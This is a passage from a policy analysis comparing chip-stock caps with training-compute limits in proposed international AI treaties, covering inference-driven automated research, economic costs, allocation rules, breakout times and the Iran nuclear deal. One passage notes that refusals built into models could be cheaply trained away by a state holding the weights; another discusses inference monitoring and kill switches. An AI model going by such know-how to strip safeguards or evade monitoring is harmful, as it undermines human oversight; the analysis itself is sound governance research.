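Even the largest attempt uses only 1/50,000 of the computation that Scher and colleagues would allow for a training run, so a training threshold would never apply to it.

If research agents each used 10 million tokens a day, these chips could run 1.7 million of them. Scher and colleagues think that at most tens of thousands of people can do the research they want to ban. Many mediocre agents wouldn't necessarily equal a few good researchers, and the agents would need other chips for their experiments. But if permitted models became good enough, a state could expand its research workforce many times over without training any models.

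The companies say automated AI research is getting closer. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development, according to a report by IFP, an American think tank. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. Anthropic also reports that its models are now clearly better than people at speeding up the training of an AI model when both have the same limited time.

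All these results come from Anthropic, which sells the models, chose the tasks and ran the tests. A model that succeeds on problems with a measurable score may still be unable to decide which problems are worth studying, and IFP finds the evidence for that ability less clear. Anthropic sees faster improvement in capabilities since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The evidence supports the claim that models can do a substantial part of the work, but it doesn't yet show that this has sped up AI progress.

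### What each limit could do

A stock cap limits how many copies of AI models can run at a time, whatever they are doing, and it works without having to distinguish training from inference. A training threshold depends on that distinction and doesn't limit the number of copies. If chip stocks keep growing as they did in 2025, the number of copies could triple in a year while every developer stayed below the threshold.

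However, the cap is useful only against activities that need many chips. A hundred chips could make 170 attempts a day at a cyberattack with the largest budget in the table, and no cap that leaves a country any AI services could prevent that. The cap works better against an automated research programme, which gains from every additional chip, but even there it weakens over time. If the inference needed for a given result keeps falling by a factor of 3.2 a year, as in the test Tadepalli used, the same chips could do 33 times as much of this work after three years.

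Negotiators could try to extend the use limit to inference by capping the computation used per task. But a task is hard to define. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that several operators may run parts of the same job without knowing about one another, and that an agent may look up results that took someone else a great deal of computation to produce. Some agents also keep learning as they work. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models that have learned to benefit from long reasoning, but this would not affect existing models.

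The alternative is to judge what the inference is for. Workload classification can distinguish inference from training in favourable cases, but a request to find security holes in a program looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Inspectors would have to read the requests. In the earlier example of a state that processes 20 trillion tokens a day, even a sample of one token in a million would come to 15 million words a day, and it would contain only about 100 tokens from a cyberattack that had used 100 million.

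Inspectors could let software do the reading, though it would then process private messages, business secrets and government work on behalf of a rival. Ansari notes that monitoring every request affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. He rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Fifteen rest on technology that companies already use, but he considers none adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. (These are largely one person's judgements, since a second rater checked only seven of them.)

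Scher and Thiergart suggest designing models to refuse work that would violate the agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current models after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. A state that holds the weights could also train the refusals away. Retraining a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount for which Scher and colleagues would require approval. To prevent this, inspectors would have to keep the weights inside a secure data centre and watch everything that happens there.

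### Ordinary work under the same cap

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest does ordinary commercial work, which a stock cap would cut along with the work of research agents.

A cap could even leave dangerous work, such as automated AI research, at full capacity. Suppose a state has 1 million chips, uses 100,000 of them for automated AI research and the rest for ordinary services, and a treaty cuts its stock by half. A government that feared falling behind would keep all 100,000 chips on research and take the whole cut from ordinary services, which would lose 56% of their capacity.

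IFP recommends that governments specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. Once research passed an agreed threshold, governments would encourage companies to shift chips and staff away from that research and towards serving customers, building applications and making AI safer. IFP also criticises a proposed ban on AI data centres because the ban would slow useful work along with AI research. It has not yet said what the thresholds should be.

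Such a rule would be a use limit, with all the difficulties of judging purpose, but inspectors might not have to read customers' messages. A company's internal accounts show how many chips it gives to its own research agents, and its employees know what the agents are working on. This evidence could be enough to check a private company whose government wants to comply. A government that wanted to cheat could register its research agents as customers, and inspectors would then have to read the requests.

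## What a stock cap costs when demand for AI grows

A stock cap costs little while a country wants fewer chips than the cap allows. Once it wants more, it can't add any, so the price of computing rises until the users willing to pay least drop out. The economy loses what those users would have gained from AI, minus what the extra chips would have cost. The higher price that the remaining users pay is mostly a transfer to the owners of the chips rather than a loss to the economy.

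### A shortage without a treaty

Chip supply already can't keep up with demand. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, identifies chip factories as the main bottleneck in expanding AI computing. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive said demand was about three times what the company could produce.

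Rental prices have risen as a result. An old chip normally gets cheaper to rent as faster ones come out, but CNAS found that an H100 costs more to rent now than it did several years ago. Since January 2026, rents have risen 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, according to figures from the venture capital firm a16z quoted in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The price level is uncertain. In mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)).

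These rent increases came while the world's stock of AI chips was on course to triple within the year. If supply tripled and rents still rose, demand at the old rents must have more than tripled. A stock frozen in January 2026 would therefore have met less than a third of year-end demand at January's rents.

The rents also suggest that owners under a cap would choose chips with better memory. In September the H200 rented for $4.56 an hour and the H100 for $3.28, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Customers pay 39% more for the H200's better memory, which a cap in H100-equivalents wouldn't count.

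### How fast demand is growing

Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes one of the few regular figures for inference. In the third quarter of 2025, its models processed 7 billion tokens a minute for customers who connect to them directly (Google, 2025). The figure passed 10 billion the next quarter (Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*) and was nearly 32 billion by the third quarter of 2026 (IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, 2026), about 4.6 times as high as a year earlier. The company also said its Gemini app had reached a billion users.

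Token counts can't be converted directly into chip counts, because a small model needs far less computation per token than a large one. Companies also rarely publish how they divide their chips between inference and other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research in 2025, but this covers only one company, and agents have become more popular since. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* attributes higher chip rental prices in China mainly to inference.

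Chip sales have grown more slowly than the number of tokens Alphabet processes. Nvidia's quarterly sales of data-centre products more than doubled in a year, from $51.2 billion (Nvidia's accounts) to $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71%, while sales to smaller AI clouds and other businesses almost tripled. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that companies and governments worldwide will put almost $1 trillion into data centres in 2026.

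Some of this spending may turn out to be a mistake. Alphabet's capital expenditure more than doubled in a year to $51.4 billion a quarter, which was more than its operations brought in. Its shares fell over 10% after it announced the results. If investors have overestimated future demand, a cap would cost less than current chip sales suggest.

### A frozen stock

Imagine a country whose chips serve 100 million answers a day at one cent each, which is exactly as many as people want at that price. A treaty then freezes its stock. Demand at one cent grows 4x a year, while better software and models let each chip serve 2x more answers a year. After two years, people want 1.6 billion answers a day at one cent, and the chips can serve 400 million. That is a quarter of the demand. In general,

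*share served after t years = (yearly growth in answers per chip ÷ yearly growth in demand)ᵗ*

The table keeps demand growth at 4x a year and varies the growth in efficiency.

| Growth in answers per chip | Served after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | 38% | 14% | 5% |
| 2x | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 3x | 75% | 56% | 42% |
| 4x or more | All | All | All |

At 2x, the price has to rise until people want only 400 million answers. The size of the increase depends on the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly demand responds to price. If each 1% increase in price reduces demand by about 1%, the price has to quadruple to four cents. If each 1% increase reduces demand by only half a percent, the price has to reach 16 cents, and if it reduces demand by 2%, two cents is enough. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this elasticity for AI.

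The cap makes a bigger difference than these figures show, because answers would have become cheaper without it. If chip rents stayed constant, a company using a chip that serves four times as many answers could sell them for a quarter of a cent each. At the middle elasticity, people would then want 6.4 billion answers a day, 16 times what the frozen stock can serve.

At the middle elasticity, each chip in the frozen stock would serve four times as many answers at four times the price, bringing its owner 16 times as much revenue. An H100 rented out all year at $2.74 an hour brings in about $24,000, so the same chip, which costs about $30,000, would bring in about $384,000 a year. The longer the cap held, the more money a smuggler could make by getting around it.

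It is hard to say whether efficiency would keep up with demand. The inference needed for a given score on one science test has fallen by about 3.2x a year. Astral Codex Ten claims that the price per token falls about 40-fold a year. At that rate, the cap in this example would never restrict anyone. But demand doesn't stay at 4x when answers get that much cheaper, because people give models longer tasks or run agents that call a model hundreds of times. According to CNAS, growth in demand has so far outpaced the gains in efficiency, and the rise in rents during 2026 supports this.

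### Who goes without

A rising price favours the users who can pay most, but ability to pay is a poor guide to how much their work benefits others. CNAS is particularly concerned about academic researchers. Congress approved $30 million to continue a programme that gives them computing power through the 2026 fiscal year, while the largest technology companies planned to invest about $690 billion, roughly 23,000 times as much.

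Small companies are also in a weak position because large ones lock in supplies with long contracts. The New Indian Express's *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that Nvidia now lists a workstation chip at $16,000, compared with the price of about $8,565 it sold for in March 2025. An Indian cloud provider quoted there expects rental prices in India to rise by 15 to 20% within 18 months, though it is forecasting prices for a service it sells.

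Companies ration AI through usage limits and service cuts as well as prices. Free users of a leading Chinese AI app who reach their limit have to wait a week, according to Shanghai Metals Market. Anthropic tightened its limits at busy hours. OpenAI scaled back its video generator Sora to free computing power for its main services (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026)). Under a cap, companies would probably make the same choices and keep the customers who pay most.

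The current shortage comes from limited factory output, which AI companies compete for with the makers of phones and laptops. Analysts quoted by CNAS expected the memory shortage to shrink the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. A treaty cap would instead reduce orders for AI chips and leave more factory capacity for other products, so phone buyers would gain from it.

The chip industry would lose most of its AI business. Suppose the world's stock had been frozen at about 60 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If chips last six years, the industry could eventually sell about 10 million a year as replacements, compared with roughly 40 million in 2026. At first it would sell even fewer, because most of the stock is new. Nvidia has also committed to buying $390 billion worth of supplies and factory capacity, so a sudden freeze would leave it with bills for chips it couldn't sell.

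### What a use limit costs instead

A use limit lets the number of chips grow, so permitted uses of AI can keep getting cheaper. But it gives up the benefits of the models it bars anyone from training, and checking compliance costs money. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty explain that factories may keep making AI chips under monitoring because a complete ban on production would sacrifice what the chips could do in permitted applications. The notes mention such a ban as an alternative if monitoring proved infeasible.

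Estimates of inspection costs are low. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario about how governments could delay superintelligence, the United States and China agree on a system of mutual checks called Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that checks would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. On investment of $1 trillion a year, that is $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Astral Codex Ten's guess is that the plan's rules would raise chip prices by "a few percent".

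These are guesses by supporters of the plan, and nobody has built the system yet. They may also leave out the largest burden of the checks, which is that some make chips less productive. If slow network links and limits on repeated calculations made every chip 20% slower, the country would lose as much computing power as if it had scrapped a fifth of its chips. That loss would still be small compared with what the country would lose by freezing its stock for two years.

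The harm from forbidding large training runs is much harder to estimate. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might deprive users of only the largest new models, but Scher and colleagues' threshold of 10²⁴ would leave them with roughly the models they have today. If the next generation could have cured diseases, the use limit might do far more harm than expensive answers would. A strict threshold would at least let developers serve customers with the chips they now use for large training runs.

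### What economists' estimates can say

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to output. Daron Acemoglu published one of the lowest well-known estimates in 2024, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would take over within ten years by the average saving on those tasks:

*4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%*

The result is the total productivity gain over the decade, and he thought even this was probably too high. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs had estimated that AI could raise world output by 7% over a similar period. In an economy of $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of America's, the two gains would be worth about $200 billion and $2.1 trillion a year.

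If a frozen stock serves a quarter of demand, the country should lose less than three-quarters of the gain from AI, because the users who drop out are the ones who would pay least. If the benefits were proportional to the number of answers, these figures would imply a loss of the full three-quarters, or between $150 billion and $1.6 trillion a year.

Both estimates are also old for this field. Acemoglu based his estimate of AI's savings on experiments in which people used early language models to write documents and answer customers. Agents that can do much of a researcher's or programmer's job could be worth far more, and those agents need the most computing. Neither estimate includes the number of chips, so neither shows how output would change if a treaty halved that number.

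Investment figures are also a poor measure of a cap's cost. The Carnegie Endowment puts the largest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2% of US output. If a treaty stopped that spending, output would fall at first, but the builders, electricity and money would gradually move to other uses. Economists can't yet put a useful number on a cap's cost. They can reasonably say only that it starts near zero and rises every year that demand grows faster than efficiency.

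### Ways to share a cap

Because states would give up more under a cap as demand for AI grows, they would bargain hard over their shares. The table shows how many million H100-equivalents four countries would get under different rules if the world cap were 20 million, about what the industry had sold by the end of 2025. The shares of population and output are approximate.

| Rule | United States | China | India | Nigeria |
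|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits for 193 states | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Present stock | 14 | 2 | Part of the other 4 | Part of the other 4 |
| Population | 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Output | 5.2 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

Equal limits for every country favour small states, sometimes absurdly. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, would be entitled to ten AI chips per person but couldn't power even a tenth of them. The 27 members of the European Union would together get 27 times as much as the United States. The US government would never agree to this worldwide, but it did impose equal limits on other countries in its 2025 diffusion rule. The rule sorted countries into three groups, which Harithas's *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) compares to flying first class, flying coach and having no ticket. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that the middle group ranged from Switzerland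 to Saudi Arabia, and that the rule gave these countries no way to move into the top group.

Basing each country's share on its present chip stock would favour the United States and be the easiest rule to introduce, since nobody would have to scrap chips. Latecomers would object that it makes a temporary lead permanent. India has refused for this reason to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets only states that tested a bomb before 1967 keep nuclear weapons. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1936 because Britain and the United States would not agree to let it have a navy as large as theirs.

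Europe would have a similar complaint. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that an ambitious European programme could take about 9 percentage points of the world's AI computing from the United States and 1.5 from China. A cap based on present stock would prevent this shift.

The talks could make matters worse, because if governments expected their share to depend on the chips they had when the treaty was signed, each would buy as many as possible beforehand. Negotiators could avoid this by basing shares on stocks at an earlier date, much as the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases measured most countries' cuts against 1990 levels. But with stocks tripling in a year, even a recent count would be far too low, and the country that had bought the most chips since then would have to scrap the most.

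Sharing chips by population would favour India and Nigeria. The United States would keep about 6% of its end-2025 stock, while Nigeria would get more chips than it could soon use or power. Sharing by economic output would better match how much computing each economy can use, but it would give least to countries that hope AI will help them grow. Countries could also dispute how to measure output. At market exchange rates, the United States accounts for about 26% of world output and China 17%. When output is adjusted for local prices, China accounts for about 20% and the United States 15%, so China would get the larger share of chips.

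Under a system of tradable allowances, a state would need one allowance for every H100-equivalent it held and could lease out any it didn't need. Suppose India received 3.6 million allowances based on its population, used a million of them and leased out the rest for $10,000 a year each. It would earn $26 billion a year, probably mostly from American companies. The original shares would determine who received the lease income, but the chips would go to the countries that could use them most profitably, so the cap would reduce world output less than it would without trading.

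American politicians might not accept paying such sums to other governments every year. Countries that leased out most of their allowances would also have to rent computing from abroad. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* warns that whoever controls the hardware can cut off these customers for political reasons. A treaty could partly address this risk by guaranteeing each country a minimum allowance it may not lease out, or by promising access to foreign data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would give middle powers a share of computing as a condition of joining.

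The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that latecomers can be persuaded to join. It gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. China and India still stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990 to pay for the switch to substitutes, then joined within two years. But companies could replace the chemicals fairly cheaply, whereas a country short of AI chips has no substitute for them. Letting latecomers grow would require either cutting someone else's share or raising the world cap.

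Trade in allowances also conflicts with the reason many governments would want a cap. If American companies could lease allowances without limit, most of the world's chips might end up in the United States again, and China would gain little security from capping the total. Limiting how many allowances one state may hold would prevent that, but it would also exclude the highest bidders, so countries with allowances to lease would earn less.

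## How quickly a state could break out of each limit

A low cap on chip stocks has an economic cost, but it lengthens breakout time, which is how long a state would need, after deciding to break an agreement, to complete what the agreement forbids. If other governments can detect and stop the attempt within that time, the state has little reason to try.

The formula for the size of a training run also gives its length:

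*time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)*

At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, a state with 1 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 2.9 days. With 10,000, it would need about 290 days.

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 14 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 145 days |
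| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 290 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years | 40 years |

A use limit alone leaves a large state in the top row of the table, with everything it needs for a violation. A stock cap moves the state down the table only if the cap is low. A cap of 870,000 chips, enough for OpenAI's inference at the end of 2025, would lengthen a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to only 3.3 days. For the run to take a year, the cap would have to be about 7,900 chips.

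No government could respond within 42 minutes. However, Scher and colleagues chose the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold partly because they expect models of that size to be harmless with current algorithms. A state that crossed it would therefore still be some way from a dangerous model, though nobody knows how far.

### Time to notice and respond

A violator also has to write the code, collect the data and connect the chips, and can pass off much of this as permitted work. Suppose preparation takes 30 days, other governments notice the run five days after it starts, and they need another 30 days to agree on a response and carry it out. (These numbers are invented.)

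| Event | Use limit, 1 million chips | Stock cap, 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Run of 10²⁶ FLOP starts | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Other governments notice | Day 35 | Day 35 |
| They act | Day 65 | Day 65 |
| Run finishes | Day 33 | Day 320 |

A state that breaks the use limit finishes training its model two days before anyone notices, while one that breaks the stock cap faces a response when its training run is 12% complete.

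The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a faster timetable. An accused state gets five days to explain itself, and a challenge inspection follows within 24 hours of the executive council calling for one. Even if the council decided at once, the process could take six days, long enough for a million chips to perform 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors stationed at declared sites should notice sooner. The draft also lets states act without waiting for a ruling, by cyberattack or air strike if necessary, though sanctions and diplomacy could not stop a three-day run.

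Chips that inspectors don't know about pose the same problem under either limit. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty estimate that intelligence services could probably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that size would take most of a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the services would have that long to find it. But if 1% of the American stock at the end of 2025 had gone uncounted, those 140,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in only three weeks.

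*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while each considers resuming in secret. In the model, the monitoring needed to deter cheating is inversely proportional to the time available for a response, so a limit that a state can break in 2.9 days needs a hundred times as much monitoring as one that takes 290 days to break. With Gan's assumed payoffs, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, because a country that is caught loses the benefits of cooperation.

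The time available also shrinks during the pause. At the start, a country that is six months behind needs 12 months to reach its rival's level. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the country would need only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. An alarm that takes ten months would therefore come too late within a year of the pause starting. In the model, cooperation becomes unsustainable after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

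Gan's numbers are illustrative assumptions and may exaggerate the danger of being overtaken. In the same calibration, a leader that waits out a three-year pause still reaches the most advanced AI before the cheat does. But the model shows an advantage of capping chip stocks. A use limit lets stocks grow, which shortens breakout time every year. If a cap froze them, the gap in the model would take as long to close in the second year as in the first.

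Better algorithms would shorten breakout time under either limit. If efficiency tripled every year, a state with 10,000 chips could match the result of today's 290-day run in 97 days a year from now, and in 11 days three years from now.

### Getting more chips

A state with too few chips for a quick breakout could build, seize or import more. How long this takes depends on what it already has.

| What the state lacks | Time to get it |
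|---|---|
| Nothing, because its chips are doing permitted work | Days, plus preparation |
| A large data centre | 4 to 12 months |
| A chip factory | 2 to 4 years |
| The whole AI chip industry | Perhaps a decade or more |

According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site, enough for roughly 770,000 H200s, would take 12 months. CNAS estimated that building a chip factory would take two to four years. The last figure is Scher and colleagues' guess for a world that had decommissioned its AI chips, the factories that made them and the factories' suppliers. They give no calculation, but the guess is plausible. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, China is trying to replicate each step of chip production and is making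 slow progress.

A violator doesn't need its own chip factory if other factories are still running. If a state with 10,000 chips secretly diverted 1% of the industry's 2026 output, about 33,000 H100-equivalents a month, and used each chip as soon as it arrived, it would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two months. With only its original chips, it would take nine and a half. A state could be faster still by seizing a data centre that a foreign company had built on its territory.

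A low stock cap therefore delays breakout much less if production is unlimited. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would let the executive council cap annual AI chip production, leaving enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. They are stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips, because a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

### Why MIRI would keep the chips

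The main objection to Scher and colleagues' plan, which they raise themselves, is that a country that defies the agreement might use existing AI chips to build a superintelligence before others can stop it. Decommissioning the chips and their supply chain would force that country to rebuild the industry first, which would be slow and conspicuous. They add that this advantage holds only as long as algorithms don't improve.

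Scher and colleagues would still allow chips and chip production under monitoring. People could keep using today's AI services, and countries would have a reason to join, since members could own chips and non-members could not buy them. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can track the chips and check how states use them. They describe the plan as a compromise between effectiveness and political feasibility, and concede they may not have struck the best balance.

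This optimism depends on strong verification and on governments willing to enforce the rules. With a million chips in place, enforcement is harder than verification, because even instant detection would leave only three days to act. But if every declared chip were decommissioned, a state with 10,000 hidden chips might have the largest stock in the world, and no other country could quickly catch up.

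### Longer breakout without scrapping chips

Under the draft treaty, states would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Each facility might, for example, have to be somewhere inspectors could reach within 12 hours from an international airport. Consolidation would speed up the response to a forbidden training run, but it wouldn't slow the run itself, and a few large sites are also the most convenient places for one. Scher and Thiergart recommend that these sites contain only AI computing, so that shutting one down wouldn't interrupt anything else.

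Shutting chips down remotely would be faster than sending anyone to do it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or that several governments could jointly issue the chips' operating licences. The licence period would have to be shorter than the breakout time. If licences lasted a month, a million newly licensed chips could complete ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP before their licences expired.

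Suitable on-chip controls aren't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop them, but the estimate assumes that the chips' owner fears being caught tampering with the controls, and a government that has openly broken the agreement no longer has that fear.

Governments might not want kill switches even if they worked. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, argues that states would be very reluctant to sign a deal whose failure could destroy a growing share of their economies, unless the deal included a way to settle disputes before anyone used the switch. A violator could also use a switch to turn off the other side's chips on the day it began its own run.

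Slow links between groups of chips would be a cheaper obstacle. A pod of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP by itself, so a violator would have to rewire the data centre or use a training method that needs little communication. Rewiring is much faster with cables and switches already in storage, so inspectors would have to track those too.

Scher and colleagues also mention moving important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the chips if their owner left the agreement. This would combine some of the benefits of both limits, because a state could use a million chips while having few on its own territory. The state would also depend on the host country for services its economy needs.

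To withdraw openly from the draft treaty, a state must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Finke recommends four months' notice, because members may need to leave quickly if an outsider starts building data centres to overtake them. Neither period would delay a state that ignored it. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bomb despite sanctions.

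### The 2015 Iran nuclear deal

Negotiators have designed an agreement around breakout time before. In 2015, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The deal between Iran and six world powers aimed to lengthen that time to at least a year for the next decade, using three kinds of limit.

| Limit on | Iran deal | Closest equivalent for AI |
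|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, out of about 19,000 installed | Number of chips |
| Material | 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | Trained models |
| Activity | No enrichment above 3.67% | Training threshold |

The limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium depended on one another. The number of centrifuges determined how fast Iran could enrich uranium, and its stock of enriched uranium represented work already done. Uranium enriched to 3.67% has undergone roughly 70% of the work needed to reach weapons grade (about 90% enrichment). With an unlimited stock of it, the same 5,060 centrifuges could have produced enough for a bomb in about a third of the time. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and put the surplus centrifuges into monitored storage.

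Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) repeatedly found that Iran was complying. In 2018 the United States withdrew and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. In 2023 a senior Pentagon official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days.

None of this was hard to detect. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Yet the Israeli and American air strikes came only that month, four years after Iran first enriched uranium to 60%.

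The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also ended inspections there. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). By November 2026, the agency had been unable to locate 440.9 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium for more than a year. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* reports that this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

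The agency doesn't know the exact location of another enrichment plant, which Iran declared in 2025 (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). Its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By then a second war had begun, and Iran was refusing to resume regular inspections while the United States threatened further attacks. Air strikes on data centres could likewise end inspectors' access to those that survive.

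Ensuring a one-year breakout time would disrupt civilian industry much more for AI than it did for Iran's nuclear program. Iran could give up most of its centrifuges without shutting down an industry, but a cap of 7,900 chips would shut down most ordinary AI services. Iran would also have needed more time to turn its uranium into a weapon, whereas a trained model is ready to use within days.

Trained models are harder to limit than uranium, because a state that sends a model abroad can keep a copy. A violator could start from an existing model and skip much of the computation. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting further training of models that predate the agreement to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of their limit for new models. A million chips would exceed the 10²³ limit in about four minutes.

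The threat of force would also be weaker than it was against Iran. Israel and the United States could bomb Iran without fear of nuclear retaliation, but the United States and China could not safely bomb each other's data centres. Even with a year's warning, each would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or resuming its own AI development.

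## How published proposals combine chip counts and use limits

Most published treaty proposals would let states keep their chips but require governments to declare them and open them to checks. The proposals mainly restrict how the chips are used, usually by banning training runs above a certain number of FLOP.

Six proposals show the range of approaches. The oldest, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is a complete draft treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that would allow a large training run if the developer passes audits. The Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let a state import advanced chips only if it regulates AI. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre,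 proposes limits on both training and inference. The other two are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI (November 2025) and the AI Futures Project's Plan A (July 2026).

| Proposal | What officials count | Cap on national stocks or production | Restricted uses | Who checks | How the limits change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Large concentrations of chips, reported by states | None | AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP banned, those above 10²¹ regulated | States, later an international agency | Review at least once a year |
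| Scholefield and colleagues | Training FLOP | None | Training above a threshold needs audits | A network of AI safety institutes | As research advances |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip imports | No imports for states without certified regulation | Whatever the certified national rules restrict | An International AI Agency | A state gains access by earning certification |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Training FLOP and inference speed | None | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP, inference above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | US authorities at first | The US may lift its pause if others don't follow |
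| Scher and colleagues | Existing and new AI chips | No stock cap; the executive council may cap production | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP banned, above 10²² approved case by case; some research banned | A technical body, with US and Chinese intelligence | Members can change the thresholds |
| Plan A | Chips, from factory to data centre | Production may grow at most fourfold a year | Training methods that governments agree are unsafe | The US and China check each other | The ceiling rises until a pause around 2035 |

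Only Plan A puts a number on the chips a whole country may have or make, and the number is enormous.

### A ban on large models

Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would forbid states to develop, deploy, transfer, possess or use any AI system that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards, such as information security rules and outside audits. The treaty would not limit how many chips anyone can have.

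The draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit is very strict because it covers possession and use. GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, had been on sale for eight months when the draft came out, and a state that joined would have had to withdraw it. Two years later, Scher and colleagues chose the same limit but applied it only to new training. By then, the limit also allowed more capable models. If training efficiency tripled each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025 could do what would have taken about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023.

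Another clause explicitly bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation went into them. It would therefore cover systems built with more efficient methods that stay below the threshold. But someone would have to decide whether a system "exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains", and the draft does not specify who.

This treaty uses information about chips only as evidence. States would report the number and location of large concentrations of "advanced hardware", meaning chips that can be used to build a system above the lower threshold. At the speed assumed in the earlier calculations, a single H100 reaches 10²¹ FLOP in 29 days, so the definition covers almost any AI chip. The draft doesn't say how many chips make a large concentration, so a state could split its chips among many sites and report none of them. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents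 provides that number.

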